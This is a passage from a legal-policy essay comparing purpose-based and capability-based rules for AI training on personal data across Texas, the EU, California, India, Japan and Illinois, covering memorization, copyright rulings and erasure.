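A promise about how data will be used only works while the data stays with people who have made it. Contracts can bind a hospital's research partners, but they offer less protection for a model that anyone can download, since a stranger may ignore the license and a thief has made no promise. This is why the part of the definition about what can be done with the data matters, although "reasonably" leaves room for argument about how hard someone would try.

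In European law, a ban on re-identification can also affect whether someone counts as able to identify a person from data. Whether the data is personal depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. The Commission's proposal cites the Court of Justice for the view that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits identification or if identification would take disproportionate effort.

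The governments' October text includes part of this idea. KIberblick describes a new Article 25a on data that has codes in place of names. Such data would not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it, but it would become personal again if the recipient passed it to someone who can, even if the recipient had good intentions.

### India's exemption for research and statistics

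India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has an exemption that could cover some AI training. Under section 17(2)(b), the Act does not apply to processing "necessary for research, archiving or statistical purposes" if the data "is not to be used to take any decision specific to a Data Principal" (the person the data describes). The processing must also follow government standards.

The Act does not define research, so it is unclear whether training a commercial drawing model qualifies. The condition also protects against a different harm from the one in the Texas exemption. A bank that used someone's data to refuse them a loan would violate it, but a website that only told its users who the runner was might not, because revealing her name is not obviously a decision about her. The website would still have to show that it was doing research or producing statistics.

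A bank that trains a credit model on old customer records is a harder case. The bank may never use an old record to make a decision about the person in it, but it will use the model to make decisions about new applicants. The words "a Data Principal" could mean the person in the record or anyone. If they mean anyone, much commercial AI training would fall outside the exemption.

The government published the standards in November 2025. Unlike the Texas exemption, they still impose some duties, including limits on how much data an organization uses and a requirement to secure it. Under the accompanying timetable, the exemption and most of the Act's duties take effect in May 2027.

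India's Act separately excludes personal data that people make public themselves. As with the Texas rule on online images, the outcome depends on who posted the runner's photograph. The Act would not apply to the photograph if she posted it, but if the race organizers did, the company would need consent or some other ground, such as the research exemption.

### Statistics and enjoyment in Japan

Japan's privacy and copyright laws both have purpose tests. The test in the privacy law is a new exception, not yet in force, for "statistical creation", which includes AI training.

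In the policy paper that preceded the reform, Japan's privacy regulator described the relevant AI work as development that can be classed as creating statistics. This suggests that calling a project "AI training" is not enough for it to qualify. A model that learns what runners generally look like fits the description fairly well, but a system meant to return information about named people does not. The policy paper does not clearly settle how to treat a model that learns general patterns but also memorizes a few records.

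The regulator planned to enforce the purpose limit by requiring the parties to publish what they were doing and agree in writing that the recipient would use the data only for statistics. The recipient's purpose would be on record before it received any data, whereas a Texas developer does not have to declare one.

Japan's copyright exception is older and concerns the photographer's rights rather than the runner's. Since January 2019, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act has allowed people to use a work when, in the government's English translation, it is "not a person's purpose to personally enjoy" the ideas or feelings expressed in it, or to let others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example, so the exception can cover a company that copies a race photograph to train software.

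Under 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, the exception fails if enjoyment is one of the developer's purposes, even if the developer also has another. The exception therefore does not apply if a developer trains a model on one photographer's work so that it will reproduce recognizable parts of those pictures. The agency also treats training and generation separately, so a lawful training copy does not excuse a user who later generates and publishes a near-copy of a photograph.

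Even when a developer's purpose is acceptable, the exception does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". Texas's training exemption has no equivalent limit.

### Whose purpose counts, and when

The AI Act also assigns responsibility when purposes differ. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a provider cannot easily advertise one use and later claim to have intended another. If another company changes the intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, Article 25 makes that company the provider, with a provider's duties. The stranger who turned the drawing model into a face search service could take on those duties.

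| Law | Operative words | Whose purpose or what ability counts | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, training exemption | "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual" | The user's or deployer's; unclear whether a stranger counts | Use or deployment | In force |
| GDPR, Article 4(14) | "allow or confirm the unique identification" | What the data makes possible | After technical processing | In force |
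| GDPR, Article 9(1) | "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person" | The controller's purpose | Each act of processing | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(e) | "create or expand facial recognition databases" | What the database can be used for | Sale or use of the scraping system | In force |
| GDPR, proposed Article 9(2)(k) | "in the context of the development and operation of an AI system" | The developer must not need the sensitive data | Development and operation | Proposal |
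| California, biometric information | "is used or is intended to be used" | Probably the business's purpose | Actual or planned use | In force |
| California, deidentified data | "publicly commits" | The holder's promise, and whether anyone can reasonably link the data | As long as the business holds the data | In force |
| India, research exemption | "not to be used to take any decision specific to a Data Principal" | The organization's planned use | Processing and later decisions | Due in May 2027 |
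| Japan, privacy exception | "statistical creation" | The disclosed purpose | Sharing and later use | Due by July 2028 |
| Japan, copyright exception | "not a person's purpose to personally enjoy" | The purpose of whoever uses the work | Each use, including copying for training | In force |

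## The case for regulating by purpose

People who defend purpose tests want privacy law to concentrate on the moment when somebody does harm with data. Their arguments come from debates about big data, language models and copyright, and several are older than the Texas exemption. Applied to AI training, they fit together like this:

1. People suffer harm when someone uses data to identify or expose them.
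2. Training usually does neither.
3. Developers cannot get consent from everyone in a web-scale dataset.
4. The law should therefore attach to the harmful use and leave training alone.

The second step is easy to accept in the case of the company with the drawing model. Its software adjusts some of the model's weights in response to the runner's photograph. Nobody at the company needs to look at the picture, and nobody learns her name or where she was that day.

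The third step rests partly on scale, because asking for consent at one second per picture in CommonPool would take one person about 400 years. The company would also have to find out who the runner is and how to reach her before it could ask, so a consent rule would give a company with no interest in her a reason to identify her.

### Regulating use instead of collection

*Big Data and Privacy* (2014) makes the general argument, recommending that policy focus more on the "actual uses" of data and less on its collection and analysis. The report came from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists, engineers and executives who advised Barack Obama.

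Their main reason was that nobody can know when data is collected what it will later reveal. Cameras and microphones pick up more than their owners need. Years later, somebody may combine the recordings with other data or invent a new way to analyze them. A stranger could learn very little from a 2005 photograph of an unnamed runner until companies built face search engines. PCAST also considered notice and consent unworkable, because people cannot make a careful choice about every new app. Landau (2015), writing in *Science*, agreed that consent was no longer realistic because it would require so many complex decisions.

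PCAST wanted the law to apply to "use events", in which a program acts on data in a way that can hurt someone. People bring a program and data together to accomplish a task, so a use event gives some evidence of intent, which collecting data alone may not. Under this scheme, training a model is analysis, and the model is its product. PCAST thought developing such a product harms nobody until someone uses it.

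A companion White House report was more cautious. According to the Technology Policy Institute, it only suggested examining whether a greater focus on use would be more productive.

Two members of PCAST's working group had a commercial interest in the question. Eric Schmidt was Google's executive chairman, and Craig Mundie was a senior adviser to Microsoft's chief executive. Mundie had just published an article in favor of controlling the use of data instead of its collection, which PCAST cited with approval. Professors from Berkeley and the University of Texas led the group. The point about unpredictable data doesn't depend on who makes it. The executives' interest is more relevant to PCAST's view that the benefits of big data are, or can be, greater than any new harms. PCAST presented this as a strong belief and did not measure the benefits against the harms.

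PCAST accepted, however, that limits on collection can work in plainly private settings, such as health care, if people can give meaningful consent. It also wanted duties of security and accountability to apply from collection through use. The Texas exemption goes further than PCAST did, because it also lifts the section's security duty.

### Nissenbaum's objection

Helen Nissenbaum, an information ethics scholar whose earlier work PCAST had cited, rejected this approach in a 2016 talk, *Must Privacy Give Way to Use Regulation?*, and a 2017 article, *Deregulating Collection*. She calls it "big data exceptionalism", the belief that big data is too valuable to be subject to the ordinary limits on collection.

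She observes that the belief suits the dominant companies' business model "suspiciously well". That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not show that it is wrong. She also objects that the argument's key terms are ambiguous and that its supporters exaggerate what the public would lose.

The word "use" is ambiguous. PCAST would class training as analysis, but it is just as natural to say that the company used the runner's photograph to train its model. On the second reading, a law on use covers training, and the two sides have to argue about whether that use is harmful. The Texas condition avoids some of this difficulty by specifying identification as the use that matters.

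Nissenbaum's deeper objection concerns power. *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use* (Schneier, 2016) summarizes a lecture in which she drew on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination, meaning one person's ability to interfere in another's affairs. A company that holds data about someone has that ability, which she considers a harm even if the company never uses it. If she is right, the first step of the argument for purpose tests is false.

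Supporters of purpose tests can reply that the law limits power too. A company that would have to pay a large penalty for naming the runner has less power over her than one that is free to name her. But the penalty limits the company's power only if the company expects the authorities to find out.

The objection is also stronger against developers that keep their data. A developer with billions of captioned photographs could start building a face search engine at any time. It would lose much of that ability if it deleted the photographs and kept only an image generator, unless the generator itself could recognize people.

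### Judging by harm and risk

Many laws give extra protection to categories of "sensitive" data, such as health or religion. Daniel Solove, a law professor, argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that these categories "can swallow up everything", because people can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data. If someone's posts about meals reveal that they have diabetes, then posts about meals are arguably health data. Solove concludes that legislators cannot decide what to regulate by looking at the data alone, and that protections should be proportionate to harm and risk.

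This supports the first step of the argument, but Solove still counts collection, along with use and transfer, among the activities whose risk the law should weigh. He and Woodrow Hartzog also argue in *The Great Scrape* (2025) that the public availability of data should not give companies that scrape it a "free pass".

Bambauer (2024), in *How to Get the Property Out of Privacy Law*, distinguishes two ways to think about personal data. A property rule lets people veto what others do with data about them, as a car owner can refuse to lend a car. A tort rule, from the law of civil wrongs, lets people use data without asking but makes them answerable for unreasonable harm, as drivers are. Bambauer prefers the tort rule, with some practices clearly forbidden and others clearly allowed, and calls consent for each use "utterly impractical in the AI era".

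One of her examples is Italy, whose regulators blocked ChatGPT in 2023 because OpenAI collected and analyzed what users typed. Yet AI companies need to monitor users to prevent serious misuse, and the AI Act requires some of the record-keeping this involves. Giving users a veto over their data would hinder that monitoring.

Solove and Bambauer give good reasons to doubt that consent should decide everything, but neither really defends a test of the developer's purpose. Their arguments lead more naturally to a test of risk. A careless driver can be liable without meaning to hurt anyone. By the same logic, a developer that releases a model that will foreseeably expose people could be liable even if it only wanted to draw runners.

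### "LLMs are not databases"

*LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout 2026), a brief for the International Center for Law and Economics that names no funder, applies the argument to large language models (LLMs). Stout argues that a model's weights hold probabilities for sequences of words, not the stored records that lawmakers imagine, and that most of its outputs are new text. The model may have invented a sentence such as "John Doe is a lawyer in Chicago" by combining a common name, a common job and a big city, in which case the sentence discloses no record.

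Stout accepts that models sometimes reproduce training text, but considers this rare. In recent tests, when developers gave a model the start of a training passage, it continued the passage word for word in roughly 1 to 4 percent of cases. He adds that the people most at risk tend to have a large online presence, so their details appear on many pages.

The legal half of the brief surveys federal privacy laws on health, credit, children, finance and video rental. Stout concludes that companies are generally liable when they disclose, misuse or fail to protect identifiable information in a regulated setting. None of these laws treats a model's weights as a record about someone, so in his view personal data memorized by a model is not a privacy violation until an output reveals it unlawfully.

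The brief is persuasive on invented facts, which are a different problem from leaked ones, but weaker on how often models reveal personal data. Stout acknowledges that the percentages come from ordinary text and do not measure whether someone can get sensitive personal information out of a model. He also reports that models are especially likely to memorize predictable strings, including addresses and phone numbers. An average over all text may therefore understate the risk for this kind of personal data.

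His legal summary oversimplifies in places. The children's privacy law requires parental consent before a service collects a child's data, so it applies before any harmful output occurs. He also writes that California does not expressly treat weights as personal information, but he does not discuss the state's 2025 provision on AI systems "capable of outputting" such information.

Stout explicitly sets aside whether developers may train on personal data. The brief therefore supports the claim that a finished model is not in itself a violation, but it doesn't show that a legislature should lift the duties that apply before and during training.

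### Copying to learn and copying to republish

Copyright lawyers make a similar argument. To count how often novelists use the word "whale", a program has to copy their novels, but nobody reads the copies. The law professor Matthew Sag calls this a "nonexpressive use", because it does not pass the author's original expression on to the public. He argues that such copying should generally be lawful, and that AI training mostly qualifies, since the model extracts statistical patterns from the works.

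Lee (2025), in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, reaches a similar conclusion through fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He argues that a work memorized by a model should not count as infringement unless the model produces an infringing output. A copy that no reader sees cannot replace the original in the market. Courts have allowed Google to keep scans of millions of books for its search service. A person who memorizes a poem does not infringe copyright until they distribute a copy.

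The comparison with human memory has an obvious weakness, since nobody can download a person's memory. Lee mentions researchers who suggest that publishing a model's weights could amount to distributing the works it has memorized. He answers that people who download the model would probably have their own fair use defenses, but that helps them more than the company that published the weights.

Some judges have accepted much of Lee's position. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup assumed that Anthropic's model had memorized the plaintiffs' books and still held that training on them was fair use. But the plaintiffs had not alleged that any user received infringing text, and Anthropic's software filtered the outputs.

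A good purpose does not excuse all copying under copyright law. In 2008 a court ruled against the publisher of a Harry Potter reference guide because the guide, despite its legitimate purpose, copied too much of the novels. Sag calls memorization "a big deal" and concedes that his argument fails if ordinary, foreseeable uses of a model produce infringing copies.

Judges also disagree about whether a good purpose for using data should count when they assess how the data was acquired. Alsup held that Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books was a separate use from training, and an unfair one. Two days later, in a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria treated downloading pirated books as part of training and considered it in light of that purpose. The same question arises in privacy law when a developer with a harmless aim has gathered its data in an objectionable way.

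The analogy to copyright covers only some of the harms that privacy law addresses. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, so a model that paraphrased a patient's file might reveal the diagnosis without infringing copyright. Copyright also offers little protection against a model that recognizes the runner in a new photograph.

### Cameras, courts and fairness tests

Defenders of purpose tests also point out that the main alternative, regulating whatever can identify a person, could cover almost everything. Any phone camera can take a picture good enough to identify someone. A general model can do many things that its developer never tried, and users keep finding more. The law could therefore reach every camera maker and every developer of a general model. Solove makes a similar complaint about sensitive data, and California's old definition of biometric information had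 a similar problem because it included the phrase "can be used".

Copyright law offers a precedent. In 1984 the Supreme Court allowed Sony to sell video recorders because they had substantial lawful uses, even though some buyers would use them to infringe. Lee treats the decision as a protection for new technology.

The objection is strong against a test of what a system could possibly do, but weaker against a test of what it does readily under conditions the law specifies. The GDPR already limits its inquiry to means that someone is "reasonably likely" to use. A narrower test like this would exclude most cameras from the law, but somebody would have to choose the threshold and measure the model against it.

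Courts have long experience with judging purpose, though it can be hard to prove. Stout explains that a report about someone's character or finances comes under the Fair Credit Reporting Act if a reporting agency supplies it and someone uses it, or expects to use it, to decide on credit, insurance or a job. Courts also begin a fair use analysis with the purpose of the copying.

Restricting data can also prevent uses that would do good. Ben-Shahar, in *Why Fear Data*, a book in progress, argues that privacy law counts the harms of data and ignores its benefits to society. His main example is car insurance that tracks how people drive. He estimates that it reduces fatal accidents by around 30 percent, yet California lets insurers track only mileage, even if the driver agrees to more. The estimate comes largely from drivers who chose to enroll, so it may not hold for everyone. His other examples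 include face recognition that helps rescue crime victims. Face recognition identifies people, and using data for that purpose ends the Texas training exemption. He defends valuable uses of data in general, whether or not they identify anyone.

Ben-Shahar also mentions AI models that reduce discrimination. To check whether a voice assistant misunderstands some groups of speakers more often, a tester needs recordings of their voices and must know each speaker's group. Volunteers alone might not be typical. This is a good reason to allow sensitive data in fairness tests, and the Texas exemption does cover "evaluating" a system. But it is a weak reason to exempt all training, since a narrower exception like the EU's Article 4a would be enough.

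### What the argument assumes

The case for a purpose test depends on facts about models and the people who use them:

- **Training exposes few people.** If users can easily recover personal text or faces from a model, the second step of the argument fails.
- **Models built for other purposes are poor at identifying people.** If a drawing model or a chatbot can recognize a face or unmask an anonymous writer with little extra work, its developer has supplied an identification tool without intending to.
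- **Someone will notice the harmful use.** A penalty deters people only if the authorities can detect the use and trace it to a person or company within their reach. If a man identifies the runner on his own computer, neither she nor the developer may ever know.
- **Precautions short of consent would add little.** Nobody can ask billions of people for permission, but developers can blur faces, remove contact details and secure the data they keep. If such measures prevent much harm at a modest cost, the difficulty of getting consent is no reason to lift those duties as well.

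## The case for rules that do not depend on purpose

A purpose test gives a person little protection if a stranger can extract her photograph from an image model without anyone noticing. Critics of such tests therefore want duties that apply regardless of the developer's purpose. For example, Illinois requires consent when a company collects biometric data, and European regulators examine what the finished model contains.

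### Consent before collection

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) dates from October 2008. Ferrero (2025), in *Identifiable to Whom?*, traces it to the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, whose technology let shoppers pay by fingerprint. The company had stored thousands of fingerprints along with financial information. Shoppers had provided this data only to make payments, but a buyer of the company's assets might have wanted to use it for something else.

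Under BIPA, a private company must tell people in writing that it is collecting their biometric identifiers, why, and for how long, and must get a written release from them. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and may not sell it. BIPA's list of identifiers is almost the same as the one in Texas law. A harmless purpose generally doesn't excuse a company from getting the release.

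In Illinois the people affected can sue, whereas in Texas only the attorney general can. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, a law firm's note, puts damages in Illinois at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that people can sue over data collected without their consent even if they show no further injury. In 2024 the legislature limited claims to one violation per person, however many scans a company takes. A federal appeals court has since applied that limit to older cases, and Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect settlements to fall.

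The legislators required consent mainly because nobody can replace a face or a fingerprint. They wrote that a person whose biometrics are compromised "has no recourse". Loevy's *NVIDIA BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed in a suit over synthetic voices, makes the same point about the voice, which people go on using every day after a voiceprint has been made from it.

The legislators added that the full effects of biometric technology were not yet known. PCAST, President Obama's science advisers, faced similar uncertainty and concluded that the law should focus on harmful uses. The Illinois conclusion is more convincing for biometrics. A bank can replace a stolen card, but punishing someone for misusing a copied faceprint does not make the copy harmless. The argument is weaker for facts that can change, such as an address.

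BIPA has one exemption based partly on purpose, for information collected "for health care treatment, payment, or operations". In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court applied it to nurses who had to scan their fingerprints to reach medicine cabinets. The court looked at what the hospital was using the scans for, so the exemption covered nurses even though it sounds as if it is about patients. Ferrero cites an estimate that a tenth of the state's workforce lost protection as a result.

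### Scans that cannot identify anyone

BIPA covers a "scan of hand or face geometry" but does not expressly require that the scan be able to identify someone. Courts have disagreed about whether to read that requirement into the act.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided the leading case, *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, in 2024. Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's software found each face, centered and scaled it, and turned it into a string of numbers called a face signature. The software compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends who had switched on face recognition, then deleted it a fraction of a second after creating it.

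The trial judge had thought it absurd to require Facebook to get consent from strangers. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because the act protects "a person's or a customer's" data and a stranger is a person. But it still ruled for Meta, reasoning that an "identifier" must be able to identify someone and that Zellmer had not shown that his face signature could. The software had once matched him to a woman, and his evidence was that the signature could predict age and gender, a combination that millions of people share.

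The Ninth Circuit approved an earlier ruling against Apple that BIPA applies if a company could use a scan to identify someone, even if it never does. This is a test of capability, though its result can depend on what other data the company holds. A face signature is a kind of embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar faces get similar lists. The court relied on evidence that nobody could reconstruct a face from the numbers, but matching requires something to compare the numbers with, not a reconstructed face. Facebook had no template of Zellmer. If it had held one, the same signature might have led to his name.

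Other judges have drawn the line elsewhere:

- **Any listed scan counts.** In two Illinois cases in 2024, *Konow v. Brink's* and *Brown v. AS Beauty*, federal judges refused to require that a scan be able to identify a particular person. Troutman, a law firm, reports a similar ruling in *Lewis v. Maverick Transportation*, where the judge held that people suing need not allege that the company used the data for identification.
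- **The company itself must be able to identify the person.** A judge dismissed a suit against the pharmacy chain CVS over passport photographs because the customers had not alleged that CVS could connect the scans to their names. They amended the complaint to say that they had typed their names and email addresses into a store terminal, and the suit went ahead.
- **It is enough that anyone could.** Ferrero proposes this reading, because data brokers can supply the missing name. Otherwise a company could collect millions of strangers' faces and avoid liability by not knowing who they are.

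Ferrero's reading best fits the reason for the act, since a stolen faceprint is just as permanent even if the thief has the names and the collector does not. Her reading also has limits, as it would exclude truck cameras that detect only whether a driver's eyes are closed. Notice is the harder problem. Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X* describes a judge who asked how a business could notify somebody it cannot identify. Ferrero accepts that companies often could not, and would have to offer face features only to users who agree. This restriction is a burden, but it falls on the company that wants the scans.

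### From face scans to AI training

In May 2026 a federal judge in California, Susan Illston, applied the *Zellmer* test to voices in *Delgado v. Meta*. The case involved an Illinois woman who had used the audio functions on Facebook and Messenger. Meta argued that it held only recordings and had never used them to identify her. Illston replied that the test was whether Meta could identify her from them, and found enough evidence for a trial, including Meta's links between recordings and accounts. MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) reports that in July she refused Meta an immediate appeal because *Zellmer* had already set the standard.

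Meta therefore won under the capability test in one case and has to defend itself at trial under the same test in another. The results differed because of the evidence, and Meta held most of it. In *Zellmer*, the company relied on a statement from one of its product managers, which the plaintiff could not rebut. People who sue under a capability test need access to the system or help from someone who has examined it.

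The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court whose region includes Illinois, added another condition in August 2026. The case concerned Samsung phones, which create face templates from their owners' photographs. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the court held that a company must control the biometric data to be liable under BIPA, and that supplying a tool that can capture it is not enough. A developer that publishes its model's weights could cite this ruling if someone else used them to scan faces, but the ruling would help much less with claims about face scans in the developer's own training set.

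Several lawsuits now test whether BIPA applies to AI training itself. Ferrero describes one against Photobucket, a photo site accused of selling face scans to AI developers. The plaintiffs include people who had no account but appeared in other people's pictures. In May 2026, journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued Google and, in separate suits, eight other companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. They claim the companies built voice products from voiceprints collected without consent, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*.

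Those cases will likely depend on what training does to a recording. A developer can argue that its software learned how English sounds and never measured any one speaker. That is plausible for a system that transcribes speech, but less so for one that can imitate a chosen narrator, because it must represent what makes that voice different from others. The drawing company would have a similar defense, and BIPA also excludes photographs. If the company never ran software to measure faces, the runner might have no claim in Illinois.

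Consent can also offer little protection. Kimery (2026), in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*, reports that Meta won a separate case because the man suing had authorized the use of his voice data. Someone who accepts a company's terms without reading them may give up the right that a consent rule was meant to protect.

### The European test of a finished model

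In September 2024, Ireland's privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The Board answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Paragraphs 29 to 43 explain how regulators should decide whether a particular model does.

Some models are designed to give out personal data about people in the training set, such as a model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to mimic their voice, or one built to answer questions about named individuals. The Board considers that such models can never be anonymous.

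Most models, like the drawing model, are not meant to produce personal data. But the Board warns that such data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even when the developer has "not intentionally designed" the model to produce it. It doesn't matter that the data is in mathematical form or that the output is partly wrong. A regulator needs evidence both that nobody can extract training data about people from the model by reasonable means and that the model's answers do not relate to those people.

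"Reasonable" here covers the methods that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators should consider the cost and time involved, the available technology, what other information people could combine with the outputs, and who could gain access to the model, including people who were never supposed to have it. The likelihood of extracting personal data, or of obtaining it from queries "intentionally or not", must be insignificant for every person in the training data.

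| Question for the regulator | Does the developer's intention matter? |
|---|---|
| Did the developer design the model to give out personal data from its training set? | Yes. If so, the model is not anonymous. |
| If not, could anyone still get such data out by reasonably likely means? | No. A harmless aim does not make the model anonymous. |
| Was it lawful to use personal data to train or run the model? | Yes. The purpose helps determine which data was necessary and whether the company had a valid legal basis. |

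A developer's intention can count against its claim that a model is anonymous but can never support it. The words "intentionally or not" make the user's intention irrelevant. If a user asks for a picture of a runner and gets the race photograph, that result is evidence that the model is not anonymous. In Texas, the same accidental result would not end the training exemption, because nobody intended to identify the woman in the photograph.

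The developer's decisions still matter. The Board expects a regulator to treat a model that only employees can use differently from one that anybody can download, since strangers may try methods that employees would not. The same weights could therefore be anonymous inside a company but no longer anonymous once the company publishes them.

The test is strict because a model fails if even one person's phone number can be readily recovered from it. A developer can hardly prove that nobody's can, since the Board points out that successful attack testing shows resistance only to the attacks the testers tried. A large model trained on the open web would have great difficulty passing.

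In another respect the test is narrow, because it concerns only people whose data went into training. Suppose the drawing model reproduces no photographs but is good at matching new pictures of a person who was not in its training data. It could pass as anonymous and still be useful for recognizing people. The GDPR would apply to whoever used it that way, but the anonymity test would not have revealed that risk beforehand.

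### Hamburg's argument and the replies

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in a discussion paper in July 2024. During training, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns how likely they are to follow one another. The authority argued that a token such as "Mia" or "ller" is not about anybody, and that the model stores only numbers about how fragments relate. When it produces a correct name and birthday, on this view, it assembles them anew. Denmark's regulator had reasoned similarly in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

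The authority still required training to be lawful, but said that unlawful training would not make the resulting model unlawful to use. The EDPB accepts this only if the developer can show that running the model involves no personal data.

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, give four replies:

1. The form of the data is irrelevant. Nobody can read a face in the bytes of a JPEG file, but the file is still personal data.
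2. Nobody can type a person's name into a statistical report and get back facts about that person, as users can with a language model.
3. Data can be personal without being accurate. A blurred picture may still be enough to recognize someone.
4. They could change a stored fact. They edited the weights of GPT-J, an older open model, so that it named Macron instead of Trump as president of the United States.

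The first reply defeats Hamburg's argument in its general form. If someone can recover the runner's name and address from a model's numbers, it doesn't matter that no single number refers to her. The fourth reply is weaker because its example is a president, whom Nolte and colleagues chose to avoid exposing a private person. A model's ability to reproduce a fact repeated on many web pages is weak evidence that it can reproduce one about somebody who appears on a single page.

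They also go further than the EDPB when they take its opinion to imply that most models trained on personal data must count as personal data. The Board said this should be decided case by case. That position is sounder, because how much a particular model retains has to be tested by experiment and can't be deduced from the mathematics of tokens or the definition in the GDPR.

### Whether a memorized work is in the model

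Copyright lawyers have the same dispute about books and songs. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the system. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that one could also find the *Times* on a toothpick by measuring the toothpick precisely enough and translating the measurements into English.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, reject this picture. They count a work as memorized if someone can reconstruct a nearly exact copy of a substantial part of the work from the model. Memorization happens during training, and a later output only reveals it. The toothpick's information is all in the instructions for reading it, whereas a model given a short opening can produce hundreds of further words that the user never supplied, so those words must have come from the model.

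This also weakens the comparison between models and video recorders, which defenders of purpose tests rely on. A recorder copies any program equally well and contains none when it leaves the factory. A model is better at producing some texts than others, and the developer's training partly determines which ones. Cooper and Grimmelmann take no position on whether any of this infringes copyright, but they argue that the law cannot assume that copying begins with the user.

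Two courts reached different results in November 2025, a week apart. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over the image model Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain, and argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument, holding that Getty's photographs had influenced the model's weights but that the weights did not store the photographs and never had.

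The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT largely reproduced in response to simple requests. The regional court held that the model's weights contained the lyrics, that keeping them there counted as reproduction even if they were stored as probabilities, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for the outputs. OpenAI relied on a European exception that allows copying for text and data mining. The court decided that the exception covers copies made to analyze works, but not lyrics that remain in the model afterwards.

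The two judgments conflict less than they appear to. GEMA showed the court model outputs that matched song lyrics, while Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion's weights contained its photographs. The courts also applied different statutes. OpenAI appealed the GEMA judgment, and in December 2025 the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

Neither case was about privacy, but the Munich reasoning would matter for a data exemption. A lawmaker may have good reasons to let developers copy data to learn from it, but those reasons do not automatically extend to what the model retains word for word.

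### Harm that nobody intended

KC and colleagues describe "compositional" privacy harms, which result from a chain of events. Each step is lawful by itself and necessary for the harm, but the result breaks the norms under which the person first shared the information.

Their example is a cancer survivor in a country where survivors don't have to tell insurers about an old diagnosis. He tells a chatbot that he fears the cancer will return. Later he asks the same chatbot to help with an insurance form. It drafts answers that never mention cancer but refer to regular hospital visits and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software reads the form and rates him a higher risk. The two companies never exchange data, and neither is trying to get around the law that protects him.

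A purpose test gives little basis for objecting here, since the chatbot's purpose was to help him and the insurer's was to assess an application. One could argue that the first company broke the GDPR's purpose limitation rule by reusing what he had said in distress. KC and colleagues answer that "personalised assistance" would cover both conversations, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how broadly a company words its purpose.

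However, a test of the model would also miss the harm in this example, because the information was in the chatbot's memory feature and not in its weights. Even if an examiner found the model completely anonymous, the man would still pay more. Preventing this would require limiting which notes the chatbot may use for which task. KC and colleagues take a middle position on memorized data. They argue that keeping it in a model already needs a legal justification, and that the harm becomes more serious as the data gets easier to reach or moves into other settings.

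### Access and erasure

The main objection to treating weights as personal data is practical. If weights were personal data, the runner could ask the drawing company what its model holds about her, and in some circumstances demand that the company erase it, but the company cannot look her up in the weights. Nolte and colleagues suggest that a developer could answer an access request by querying the model systematically, perhaps with prompts the person proposes, and explaining that the results are incomplete and may be invented.

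Erasure is harder, because the energy alone for training a large model can cost several million dollars and a developer cannot retrain for each request. Researchers are working on "unlearning", or altering a model's weights to remove particular data, but Nolte and colleagues describe the methods as far from ready. After they edited GPT-J, it answered "Macron" to the question they had used for the edit but still answered "Trump" when they reworded it.

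Nolte and colleagues reply that a duty does not disappear because it is hard to perform. They are right as a matter of law, because whether a model holds someone's address does not depend on how hard it is to remove. The GDPR also allows some flexibility. Under Article 11, most of these rights do not apply when an organization can show that it is unable to identify the person in its data, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. The runner could supply her name and the photograph, but most people in the training set would never make a request.

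The objection is strongest for open-weight models. If the weights are personal data, uploading, downloading and adapting them all count as processing, and each organization doing so needs a legal basis. Nolte and colleagues warn university researchers that they may be responsible too, with fines of up to €20 million for the most serious breaches. A small laboratory that downloads a model has no list of the people whose data it contains and no means of retraining it. The original developer cannot remove the runner's photograph from copies others have already downloaded, so the duty protects her best if the developer has to meet it before release.

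## Can personal data be recovered from language models?

Defenders of purpose tests assume that training exposes few people. The low extraction rates that Stout cited do not show whether this is true, because they were measured on ordinary text rather than personal details.

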